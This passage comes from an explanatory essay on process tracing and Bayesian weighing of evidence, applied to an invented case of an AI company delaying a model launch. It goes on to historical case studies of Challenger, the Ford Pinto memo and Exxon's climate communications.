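When strong tests aren't available, several weak ones can add up. Bennett compares them to circumstantial evidence in court and adds that they must be independent of one another. Repeated speeches by the same chief executive are not independent. Side effects that the explanation predicts would be better evidence, such as the company hiring outside biologists in the week after the evaluation. Collier finds a clue of this kind in "Silver Blaze", where some sheep have gone lame because the trainer practised on them before trying to injure the horse.

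### Vivid documents, easy hoops and missing records

Researchers often call a document a smoking gun because it is vivid. In the 1960s, historians uncovered a meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military leaders in December 1912. Some took it as a smoking gun for the theory that Germany's elite had plotted to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often said warlike things he didn't mean. Van Evera explains that the value of the evidence depends on how plausible the critics' account is. The Ford Pinto memo, which put a price on deaths in car fires, raises the same problem. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a furious message from an executive about the cost of safety testing. Before treating it as a smoking gun, a researcher should find out how often the executive sent such messages when nothing came of them.

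Passing a hoop test shows only that an explanation is still possible, though a good story can make it look like proof. If a model fails its evaluation and the company postpones the launch a week later, the failure seems to explain the delay. But the same two facts would be true if the company had postponed the launch because it ran out of chips.

The opposite mistake is to treat missing evidence as a failed hoop test when the prediction was never certain. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Others reply that no conspiracy is mentioned in the leaders' private letters and diaries or in the official archives. The first group answers that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera observes that the two sides agree about the evidence but disagree about how certain it was that a conspiracy would leave records.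 He recommends that researchers say how certain and how unique they take each prediction to be, so readers can see where such disagreements lie.

Sometimes finding nothing is strong evidence. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from Bennett and Checkel, in which someone feels in a pocket for change and would almost certainly find any coins that were there. Similarly, if executives discussed an evaluation at the meeting where they chose to delay a model, complete minutes should mention it, so finding no mention is strong evidence that they didn't discuss it. Finding no mention on the company's blog is not strong evidence, because the company chooses what to publish there.

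### Sequence and cause

Even a full record of events may not show that one event caused the next. Wang discusses Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Bakke found that foreign fighters arrived, schools and training camps followed, and insurgents then used more radical tactics such as suicide bombing. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt objected that Bakke had no evidence of what would have happened without the fighters or the camps. She suggested comparing the war with similar conflicts that foreign fighters did not join.

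In the invented case, a researcher could look at the company's earlier launches. If a previous model failed the same evaluation and the company still released it on time, the safety explanation would look weaker. The researcher could also look at how the company delayed the launch. If executives moved it to the week when new chips were due, that would favour the chip-shortage explanation. If they refused to set a date until the model passed a second evaluation, that would favour the safety explanation.

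Mahoney suggests breaking a long causal claim into shorter links, which are easier to check. Barrington Moore argued that England could not have become a democracy while its traditional peasantry survived, and that the enclosure of common land was essential to removing it. If both claims are true, enclosure was necessary for English democracy. Likewise, if the head of safety refused approval only because of the failed evaluation, and the launch would have gone ahead without that refusal, then the failed evaluation was necessary for the delay.

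The second of those claims is hard to establish. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, illustrate the difficulty with a patient, Ann, who recovers after a doctor prescribes a medicine. Suppose she could have got the medicine only by prescription, and it cures anyone who would otherwise stay ill. In their example, evidence that she took it puts the probability that the prescription caused her recovery at two-thirds. More evidence about the steps between prescription and recovery can't raise that figure, because she might have recovered anyway. They conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests.

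Mahoney's approach can therefore produce a smoking gun only when the researcher already has good grounds for both links. In the invented case, confirming that the head of safety refused approval would not rule out the possibility that the launch would have slipped anyway. The researcher would also need evidence against the rival explanation, such as proof that the chips were ready.

### Whether the four types are needed

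The main criticism of the four tests, made by Fairfield and Charman (2017) in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, is that evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, so sorting it into types is unnecessary. They also object to comparing an explanation only with the claim that it is false, because an explanation can be false in many ways. Suppose police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it.

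The memo in the invented case has the same problem. It is strong evidence against the view that executives were thinking only about chips, but weak evidence against the view that they were short of chips and used the failed evaluation as a respectable excuse, since they might then have written the same memo. Whether a document is a smoking gun therefore depends on which rival explanations it is tested against.

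Defenders of the tests mostly accept that strength is a matter of degree. Van Evera said so from the start, and in his 2019 addendum Collier endorsed treating his two categories as continuous scales. Humphreys and Jacobs keep the names as an aid to thinking. Barrenechea and Mahoney, in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, treat the tests as zones in a continuous space. Even Fairfield and Charman later generalised the typology, in *Test Strength* (2022), into measures of how strong a test is likely to be.

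The names of the tests are most useful for planning a search. If every prediction on the list is a straw in the wind, the researcher knows to look for records that could better distinguish between the explanations. Once the researcher has the evidence, the names matter less than how much more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under each of its rivals.

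## Weighing evidence with probabilities

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a researcher's beliefs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the researcher thinks an explanation H is, compared with a rival R, before seeing the evidence E. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that H is three times as probable as R, which gives H a probability of 75% if H and R are the only possible explanations. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|R), is the probability of finding E if H is true divided by the probability of finding it if R is true. The posterior odds are the odds the researcher should hold after seeing E.

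*Bayesian Answers*, an introduction by Humphreys and Jacobs, illustrates Bayes' rule with a deck of cards. The chance that a card drawn at random is the jack of spades is 1 in 52. If someone reports that the card is a spade, the chance rises to 1 in 13. The odds form of the rule gives the same answer. Before the report, the odds are 1 to 51. The jack of spades is certain to be a spade, but only 12 of the other 51 cards are, so the likelihood ratio is 51/12, or 4.25. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 12, which is a chance of 1 in 13.

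### The four tests on one scale

The invented case of the postponed launch can show the four tests in numbers. H is the explanation that the failed safety evaluation alone caused the delay, and R is the rival explanation that a chip shortage alone caused it. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if H is true | Probability if R is true | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
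|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

The last column compares the probabilities under H and R that the evidence would be missing. For the hoop test these are 0.05 and 0.50, so missing evidence cuts the odds of H against R to a tenth of what they were.

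Van Evera's certainty corresponds to a high P(E|H), and his uniqueness to a low P(E|R). Both probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no sharp boundary between his types of test. For example, if P(E|H) stays at 0.95 while P(E|R) falls from 0.50 to 0.02, a hoop test gradually becomes a doubly decisive one.

With these numbers, an explanation that starts at even odds still has a probability of about 9% after failing a hoop test. Eliminating it would require P(E|H) to be exactly 1. A smoking gun can be improbable even when the explanation is true. The chief executive's memo, for example, has a probability of 30%. Fairfield and Charman point out that one of Bennett's examples of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, only quadruples the odds.

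### Three readers of the same evidence

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between the evaluation and the chip shortage as the cause of the delay, then finds three things. The company repeated the evaluation before launching the model in May, which it does about half the time anyway. In a memo of 9 March, the chief executive ordered the delay and gave the evaluation as the reason. Executives moved the launch to the week when new chips were due, which fits the chip-shortage explanation better.

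The repeated evaluation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50, which raises the odds to 1.9 to 1. The memo has a likelihood ratio of 15, which raises them to 28.5 to 1, a probability of 97%. If executives would have chosen that week with a probability of 0.10 under H and 0.40 under R, their choice divides the odds by four, to about 7 to 1, or 88%.

A sceptical reader and a generous one could look at the same three findings and choose other numbers:

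| Likelihood ratio | Researcher | Sceptic | Generous reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluation | 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 | 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 | 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 |
| Memo | 0.30/0.02 = 15 | 0.30/0.10 = 3 | 0.40/0.01 = 40 |
| Launch in the week the chips were due | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 | 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 | 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 |
| Posterior odds | 7.1 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 76 to 1 |
| Probability of H | 88% | 38% | 99% |

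None of these numbers is absurd, yet the sceptic thinks the chip shortage more likely and the generous reader is almost sure of the opposite. Most of the gap comes from the memo. Accepting the researcher's ratio for the memo, and changing nothing else, would raise the sceptic's probability from 38% to 75%. Investigating how often this chief executive gives false reasons in internal messages would therefore be the most useful next step.

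Disagreements grow as evidence accumulates, because the likelihood ratios multiply. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper imagine a study of why a democracy collapsed. Nine observations favour the researcher's explanation, one of them a secret memo, and three favour the rival. If the researcher gives the memo a ratio of 50 and every other observation a ratio of 5 for the explanation it favours, the odds for the researcher's explanation are 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees on which explanation each observation favours, but uses ratios of 2 and 1.5, gets odds of about 15 to 1.

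### Two statements from one press office

Multiplying ratios this way is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose the company's press office tells a newspaper that it delayed the model for safety reasons, then repeats this to a second newspaper. The first statement might have a probability of 0.60 if the evaluation caused the delay and 0.20 if the chip shortage did, which gives a ratio of 3. Treating the second statement as independent, with the same ratio, gives 3 × 3 = 9 and takes a researcher from even odds to 90%.

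But a press office that has given a reason once will almost always repeat it. The right question is how probable the second statement is given the first:

P(E1 and E2|H) = P(E1|H) × P(E2|E1 and H)

If the second statement has a probability of 0.95 under H and 0.90 under R once the first is known, its ratio is only 1.06. The two statements together have a ratio of about 3.2, so the researcher's probability for H should rise only to 76%. Treating ten such statements as independent would multiply the odds by 59,049, but conditioning each on the earlier ones gives a factor of about 5.

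The earlier calculation has a milder version of the same problem. If the chief executive used the evaluation as an excuse, the company would probably have repeated it to make the excuse believable. Given the memo, the repeat might have a probability of 0.90 under R instead of 0.50. That would lower its likelihood ratio from 1.9 to 1.06 and the researcher's final probability from 88% to 80%.

Asking whether one source influenced another isn't enough to detect dependence. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an urn with two red marbles and one black. If someone draws two without looking, the first has a two-thirds probability of being red. If the second is black, the first must be red, although the second draw can't have affected the first. Similarly, an interview in December can't have influenced a newspaper article from May, but the interviewee may have read the article.

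They also recommend defining testimony as "this source said X", because the researcher has observed the statement, not the fact it reports. How far to trust a source depends on which explanation is true. A press officer has little reason to lie if the evaluation caused the delay, but may have a strong reason if the company mismanaged its chip supply. The researcher should account for that difference in the two likelihoods instead of first rating the source's general reliability.

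### Fairfield and Charman: comparing whole explanations

Fairfield, who studies the politics of taxation in Latin America, and Charman, a physicist, want researchers to compare specific, mutually exclusive explanations. Adding an explanation can greatly change the result. In the invented case, if the failed evaluation and the chip shortage both contributed to the delay, the repeated evaluation would have a probability of 0.95, the memo perhaps 0.20, and the choice of week 0.40. If all three explanations start out equally probable, "both" ends at 70%, "evaluation alone" at 26% and "chips alone" at 4%. The odds between the last two are still 7 to 1, but "evaluation alone" falls from 88% to 26% because the comparison now includes "both".

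*A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's book, argues that each new explanation requires only one more comparison for each piece of evidence. Researchers can compare every explanation with the same one, just as a shopper who weighs a watermelon and a cantaloupe against peanuts also knows how the two fruits compare. This answers Zaks's worry that the number of comparisons grows rapidly as researchers add explanations.

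Fairfield and Charman measure evidence on the decibel scale used for sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 is 0 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. The researcher can add decibels instead of multiplying ratios, so the three findings together weigh roughly 2.8 + 11.8 − 6.0, or 8.5 decibels. Fairfield and Charman argue that people judge evidence more consistently on this scale because hearing and other senses also respond to proportional changes. They suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, which is the difference between a quiet bedroom and normal conversation. By that standard, the memo is clear but not decisive evidence, at about 12 decibels.

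They apply the method to a Chilean reform of 2005 that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argues that the right-wing opposition gave in because the president had publicly challenged it to act on its own candidate's complaints about inequality. One rival explanation is that institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate. Another is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose, because fewer of their assets now qualified for the subsidy.

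Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman give this 30 decibels against the institutional explanation, because the same institutions had failed to produce agreement before, but only 3 against the explanation about assets. A finance ministry official and the former president also said that the public challenge had made the difference. Fairfield and Charman treat their statements as one item, because the two men's offices would have talked to each other and reached similar views, and give it 10 decibels against each rival. Together the two items amount to odds of 10,000 to 1 against the institutional explanation but only about 20 to 1 against the one about assets.

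### Humphreys and Jacobs: starting from a causal model

In *Integrated Inferences*, Humphreys and Jacobs begin with a causal model that sets out which factors can affect others and how probable each effect is. They update the model with evidence from inside a case and with data from many cases. They have also written an R package for this, called CausalQueries.

An invented record of 40 launches shows how the two kinds of data combine. Of the 20 launches that followed a failed evaluation, 12 were late. Of the 20 that followed a passed evaluation, 6 were late. If the two groups are otherwise alike and failing an evaluation never speeds up a launch, about 6 of the 12 late launches would have been late anyway, so the chance that the failure made the difference for any one of those 12 is a half. Suppose researchers then find a memo that is 15 times as probable if the failure made the difference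 as if it did not. The chance rises to 94%. If 11 of the 20 launches in the second group had been late, the starting chance would have been 1 in 12, and the same memo would have raised it to only 58%.

In the 2015 version of this approach, Humphreys and Jacobs sorted cases into types by what would happen with and without the supposed cause. The labels come from medicine, where a "destined" patient recovers with or without treatment and, in a "beneficial" case, the patient recovers only with treatment. Fairfield and Charman find these types cumbersome for finding the best explanation of a single event, because they can't be observed and don't show how the cause worked. They prefer to ask directly how probable the evidence is under each explanation.

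The two approaches also obtain likelihoods differently. Fairfield and Charman ask researchers to imagine a world in which an explanation is true and judge how surprising the evidence would be there. Humphreys and Jacobs derive the likelihoods from the model. Fairfield and Charman reply that someone still has to choose the model's numbers, so the model may provide "only a veneer of objectivity". Jacobs, in *Leaning In to Analytic Explicitness*, accepts that a model can be entirely subjective, but argues that it lets readers see the assumptions behind each likelihood and requires the likelihoods to be consistent with one another.

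Jacobs also criticises how Fairfield and Charman draw conclusions about several cases. They reanalyse a study of opposition to authoritarian governments in Southeast Asia by adding up evidence from the Philippines and Vietnam. Jacobs objects that the result then applies with equal force to Thailand, where nobody has examined the evidence. He would include an estimate of how much the countries differ. The same caution is needed when applying a finding about Anthropic to OpenAI.

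For most lab decisions, Fairfield and Charman's approach is easier to use, because researchers don't have records of dozens of comparable launches. Humphreys and Jacobs's approach would become more useful if companies had to report every evaluation and delay in a standard format.

### The dispute over invented numbers

Nobody can measure the probability that a chief executive would write a particular memo. Physicists can calculate likelihoods from a theory and a description of their instruments, but Fairfield and Charman concede that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning an interview into a number. They warn that putting numbers on vague judgements may make them look more precise than they are. Giving a range, such as 0.02 to 0.10, doesn't solve this problem, because the researcher still has to make up both ends.

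They defend the numbers as a way for people to find out what they disagree about. Two historians who differ over whether a memo is "strong evidence" may not notice that one of them suspects the memo is an excuse and the other doesn't. Bennett cites Humphreys's remark that researchers had to make such judgements anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them transparent and more reliable. The example of the three readers supports the claim about transparency, but whether the judgements also become more reliable is an empirical question.

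Weighing evidence with probabilities is least reliable when the evidence is mixed. Jacobs considers such cases ideal for the method, because informal analysis offers no principled way to weigh a few strong pieces of evidence against many weak ones. Fairfield and Charman agree that it helps keep track of the evidence, but caution that small changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion in these cases. Both points are right, because Bayes' rule combines the probabilities consistently but doesn't correct poor estimates.

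Prior odds raise a similar difficulty. Bennett discussed three explanations for why no country had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and said they seemed equally plausible at first glance. He then gave one, a moral taboo, a prior probability of 40% and the other two a combined 60%. Fairfield and Charman object that equally plausible explanations should have had a third each. They allow researchers to base priors on background knowledge, use equal priors, or try several. In later work, they recommend reporting likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors. A reader who thinks an explanation far-fetched will demand stronger evidence for it, as reviewers already do informally. In the invented case, someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the chip shortage would end at 64% for the evaluation instead of 88%.

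Equal priors aren't neutral either. Bouchat, in the same symposium as Jacobs and Bennett, argues that using them implies an ignorance that researchers who know a subject well don't have. Equal priors also depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. With two explanations, the failed evaluation starts with a 50% chance of having played a part. Adding "both" as a third explanation raises that starting chance to 67%.

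The kind of bias Zaks warns about compounds as the likelihood ratios are multiplied. A researcher who unconsciously doubles ten ratios in favour of a preferred explanation makes the final odds 1,024 times too high. A high probability can also rest on poor evidence. Starting from even odds, three circumstantial clues with a ratio of 4 each raise the probability to 98%, even if none of them comes from the people who made the decision.

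Defenders partly answer these criticisms by pointing out that a sceptic can redo the calculation from the published numbers. Fairfield and Charman also tested how far their own conclusion about Chile depended on their choices. They report that a reader would remain unconvinced only by starting with extremely strong priors against Fairfield's explanation or by judging the evidence far weaker than they do. But publishing the numbers protects against bias only if readers check them, and Fairfield and Charman worry that a long series of explicit steps can lull readers into accepting the reasoning.

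Zaks also considers the time researchers spend learning the method a drawback. Fairfield and Charman themselves found that a day or two of intensive workshops was not enough for their students, whose reasoning could get worse before it got better. Their analysis of six observations about Chile was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered Chile and three other cases. Bennett knows of nobody who wants researchers to write up every piece of evidence this way, and expects most to use the reasoning informally or to work through only one or two important items. Working through so few items would be sensible when the explanation of a lab's decision depends on a single disputed memo.

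### Counting evidence, and asking other people or machines

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper try to avoid judging how strong each piece of evidence is. The researcher only decides which explanation each observation favours, and counts. They imagine a pool of all the observations the researcher could have made. The researcher's explanation implies that more than half of the pool favours it, and the rival implies that at most half does. In their example, nine of twelve observations favour the researcher's explanation. When they average over all the shares that each explanation allows, this count is about 20.7 times as probable under the researcher's explanation as under the rival. The ratio falls to 2.7 if they replace the rival's average with the share that best fits the count, which is exactly half. They would set the rival aside if the first ratio is at least 20 and the second is above 1.

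In the same model, if the researcher were only 1% more likely to find a favourable observation than an unfavourable one, the first figure would fall to 20, the edge of the cut-off. Counting the secret memo as ten observations raises the tolerable bias to a factor of 2.33, but that requires the researcher to judge the strength of evidence again. The calculation is a useful warning for anyone studying AI labs, because companies choose much of what outsiders can see. The method is also weak because it treats the majority of the pool as a stand-in for the truth, and most of the available documents may count against a true explanation if the company wrote them. Fairfield and Charman quote Leibniz's advice to weigh evidence rather than count it.

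Another way to check one researcher's numbers is to ask other people for theirs. Bennett, Fairfield and Theo Milonopoulos proposed an experiment to test whether estimates from a crowd are better than those of a single scholar, but by 2022 they had not won funding for it. Agreement would be fairly easy to measure, but accuracy is harder because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a memo. Bennett's best suggestion is to withhold one extremely powerful piece of evidence and see whether people given only the rest come close to the explanation that the withheld piece supports.

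Language models could supply such estimates with little effort, but two studies give reasons for caution. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models evidence for and against answers to questions. Supporting evidence raised every model's confidence. With conflicting evidence, only GPT-4o showed the expected fall in both confidence and accuracy, and only when it stated its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to say which of two people, a man and a woman, was a doctor and which a nurse, and to estimate how often male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. The study compared each model's stated conclusion with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. According to its title, the models showed the same kind of inconsistency that people do. Newer models may do better, but the same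 comparison is an easy way to check any model before trusting its likelihoods.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper gave AI a narrower task when they applied their method to six published papers. One AI agent read each paper charitably and another read it sceptically, and an observation counted only if both agreed on which explanation it favoured. The researchers then checked the coding by hand. Using opposed readers is a good precaution against accepting a paper's argument uncritically. But two agents that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training.

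## Four cases from other industries: Challenger, the Ford Pinto, Exxon and DuPont

Researchers have spent decades studying disputed safety decisions in other industries, often with far better records than anyone has for an AI company. In the four cases below, they checked a popular explanation against internal documents and sometimes rejected it. None of the researchers calls the work process tracing. The studies of Challenger, the Pinto and DuPont use much the same reasoning under other names, while the Exxon study mainly measures what the company told different audiences.

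### Challenger: a decision with a ten-year history

Thirty-four engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986 about whether the space shuttle Challenger should fly the next morning. The forecast was for unprecedented cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly, and they recommended against launching. NASA managers attacked the engineers' analysis. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, overruled their own engineers, and returned to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

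Most people accepted an explanation that the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the "amoral calculator" model. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so it depended on fees from satellite companies, and more flights meant more fees. On this account, managers knew the danger, broke rules about reporting it and launched to protect the schedule. Vaughan believed this when she began her research, and recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that it looked like "a typical case of misconduct".

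Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She used her own interviews and the whole collection of files that the presidential commission on the accident had left in the National Archives. The files held more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, including over 9,000 pages of sworn testimony. She calls her study a historical ethnography.

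The first evidence against her starting view came from NASA's rule books. The commission had identified rule violations on the eve of the launch and on two occasions in 1985. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of how she chose the three most controversial actions and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. For example, the commission had taken "waivers" to mean that managers were recklessly setting requirements aside, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure. The claim that managers knowingly broke rules therefore fails a hoop test, because it can only be true if there was a rule against what they did.

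That result doesn't clear the managers of gambling with lives, because people can gamble while following every rule. Vaughan needed evidence about what they believed, and she said in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that checking the "alleged" violations took her back into the history of earlier decisions. She found engineers and managers recommending flight together. If managers had been overriding safety to keep to the schedule, the files from those years should have shown them overruling engineers' objections. Boosters sometimes came back damaged, and each time the engineers identified a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and classed the risk as acceptable. Several flights without damage would follow, and then a new kind of damage would appear. Over the years the amount of damage that counted as normal grew, although nobody decided to accept a large increase.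 Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

Schedule pressure is still part of this explanation, but it works differently. It discouraged engineers as well as managers from stopping flights for the long tests that would have shown why the joints behaved as they did. An account of the launch that started with the events of 27 January would have missed this.

Vaughan uses structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside the group working on the boosters stepped in. NASA had tried to prevent this problem. Before each flight, several layers of reviewers who had not worked on a component aggressively questioned the people who had. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers depended on briefings and summaries, and could challenge only what the engineers chose to present. Rules meant to spread information produced more paper than anyone could read, and division of labour, distance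 and technical language also kept information from people. The same conditions arose on the evening of the teleconference. While the contractor's managers conferred with their line on mute, people in Alabama and Florida didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be called off.

Another rival explanation was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve harmony. The magazine Astronomy describes it as the dominant theory until Vaughan's book appeared. Groupthink fits the silence of several participants who had relevant information, but it fits poorly with an evening of open argument among 34 people at two organisations. Vaughan attributes the silences to professional norms, under which some people deferred to their superiors and others felt they had not worked on the boosters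 recently enough to speak.

Vaughan's critics say she lets the managers off too lightly. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studies accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that she attributes to culture what should be attributed to power. Some evidence supports him. Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, had warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed seal could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. During the break in the teleconference, according to testimony to the commission, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan reports that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but no disaster. That finding rests partly on what people said after the accident had killed seven people, when they had reason to remember being less worried.

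The normalisation account better explains why the engineers had no convincing case ready. After the accident, two commission staff who were not engineers plotted temperature against damage for all the launches and found a clear correlation, using data that the engineers already had. The power account better explains why the contractor's managers reversed a recommendation that their own engineers still supported.

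After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had similarly come to treat strikes by falling foam as acceptable. This supports Vaughan's mechanism, but the evidence is not fully independent because she worked for the investigation and helped write its report.

A researcher who suspects that an AI company broke its safety framework should start, as Vaughan did, with the exact rules in force at the time, and then find out how the company treated earlier warning signs of the same kind. How to interpret a worrying test result depends on whether it was the first or staff had already explained away six like it.

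### The Ford Pinto: a false smoking gun

The amoral-calculator model was more popular than the evidence for it justified. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky, who reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But even Vaughan counted the Ford Pinto as support for the model, because Ford's written calculations had come to light.

The Pinto was a small car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it and start a fire. Ford didn't change the design for years. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) gave the reason as an internal cost-benefit analysis, "which places a dollar value on human life" and which had found earlier changes unprofitable. The calculation has appeared in business ethics courses ever since:

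| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of altering the vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

Ford's safety engineers wrote the analysis in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to oppose a stricter rule on fuel systems. Without that context, it looks like a company deciding to let 180 customers burn to save $88 million. But the 12.5 million vehicles it counts are the cars and light trucks of every manufacturer in the American market, and Ford sold far fewer Pintos than that a year. The analysis dealt with fuel leaking in rollovers, while the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions.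 The value of a life came from NHTSA's own calculations. The Pinto had also been on sale for about three years by then, so the analysis can't have influenced the original design.

In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) use original documents and interviews to argue that there was never a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They call their study an organisation and network analysis, and they attribute the standard story to a focus on decision-makers in a single company. In their account, the Pinto resulted from separate departments doing their routine work, and the industry and its regulations shaped what each department thought normal. This resembles Graham Allison's organisational model, in which routines can produce an outcome that nobody planned.

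Ford's famous memo was a cost-benefit analysis of a new rule, sent to the regulator. If Ford had secretly priced lives against a repair to the Pinto, it would very probably have sent such an analysis, say with a probability of 0.9. But a company that had never made that calculation would probably have sent one too, say with a probability of 0.8, because companies argued with that regulator in this way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the memo barely changes the odds that Ford secretly made the calculation. Readers mistook the memo for a smoking gun because they compared Ford's guilt with a world in which no company would ever put a price on a life.

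Discrediting the memo doesn't clear Ford. In 1978 a California jury awarded heavy punitive damages to a boy badly burned in a Pinto fire, and an appeal court upheld a reduced award in 1981. The court relied on other evidence, including Ford's crash tests, the low cost of possible fixes and testimony from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, that senior managers had gone ahead knowing the tank was vulnerable. Mother Jones had also obtained a confidential cost analysis that Ford did not send to Washington, and that kind of document is better evidence of what the company privately believed.

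A third explanation is that weight and price targets can rule out a safer design early on, before anyone calculates what it would save. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing about Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, lists the accusation that Ford had rushed to market a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. This explanation is compatible with Lee and Ermann's, since a weight limit is the sort of rule that departments follow without reconsidering it.

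People still misread the Ford memo even when it is described accurately. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis*, a web page for students, correctly describes it as a memo that Ford sent to NHTSA, but still calls it infamous. To understand the memo, a reader also needs to know what NHTSA had requested and which product the figures described.

AI companies produce similar documents. A company that opposes a safety bill may send legislators an estimate of what compliance would cost and how few accidents it would prevent. The estimate would be good evidence of how the company lobbies. Using it to explain why the company released a particular model without further testing would repeat the Pinto mistake, unless other records connected the two.

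### Exxon: comparing private and public statements

In the Pinto case, a document written for outsiders was mistaken for private reasoning. The research on Exxon deliberately separates what the company told outsiders from its private reasoning. The question is why Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate change from the late 1980s. The company may have shared the uncertainty of scientists at the time, or its managers may have known the science and misled the public to protect the business.

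ExxonMobil had challenged its critics to read all of the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They gathered 187 documents, including some internal papers that journalists had uncovered and many scientific publications that the company had listed in its defence. They compared these with "advertorials", paid advertisements laid out like editorials, in *The New York Times*. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans, that it was serious, and that it could be solved.

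The results for the first of these questions were:

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged that warming is real and human-caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. There were similar gaps on the other questions. For example, 64% of all the advertorials expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Twenty-four documents dealt with the risk that climate policy would leave fossil fuels unusable in the ground, and none of them was an advertorial.

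Supran and Oreskes sensibly guarded against hindsight. Scientists in 1982 could reasonably doubt that warming had begun, so they did not count such doubts in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about the human role in documents up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, reached the two conclusions in those years. The rule makes a big difference to the results for the internal documents, nearly all of which date from before the 1990 report. Without it, only 17% of the internal documents taking a position simply acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61% mix acknowledgement with doubt. That mix fits an organisation whose scientists expected warming and were honest about what they didn't know. But a 1997 advertorial that claimed not to know what role man-made gases "might play in warming the planet" came after both cutoffs, so the earlier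 uncertainty does not excuse it.

One of the two researchers coded all the documents, so that researcher's expectations could have affected the results. As a check, both researchers separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

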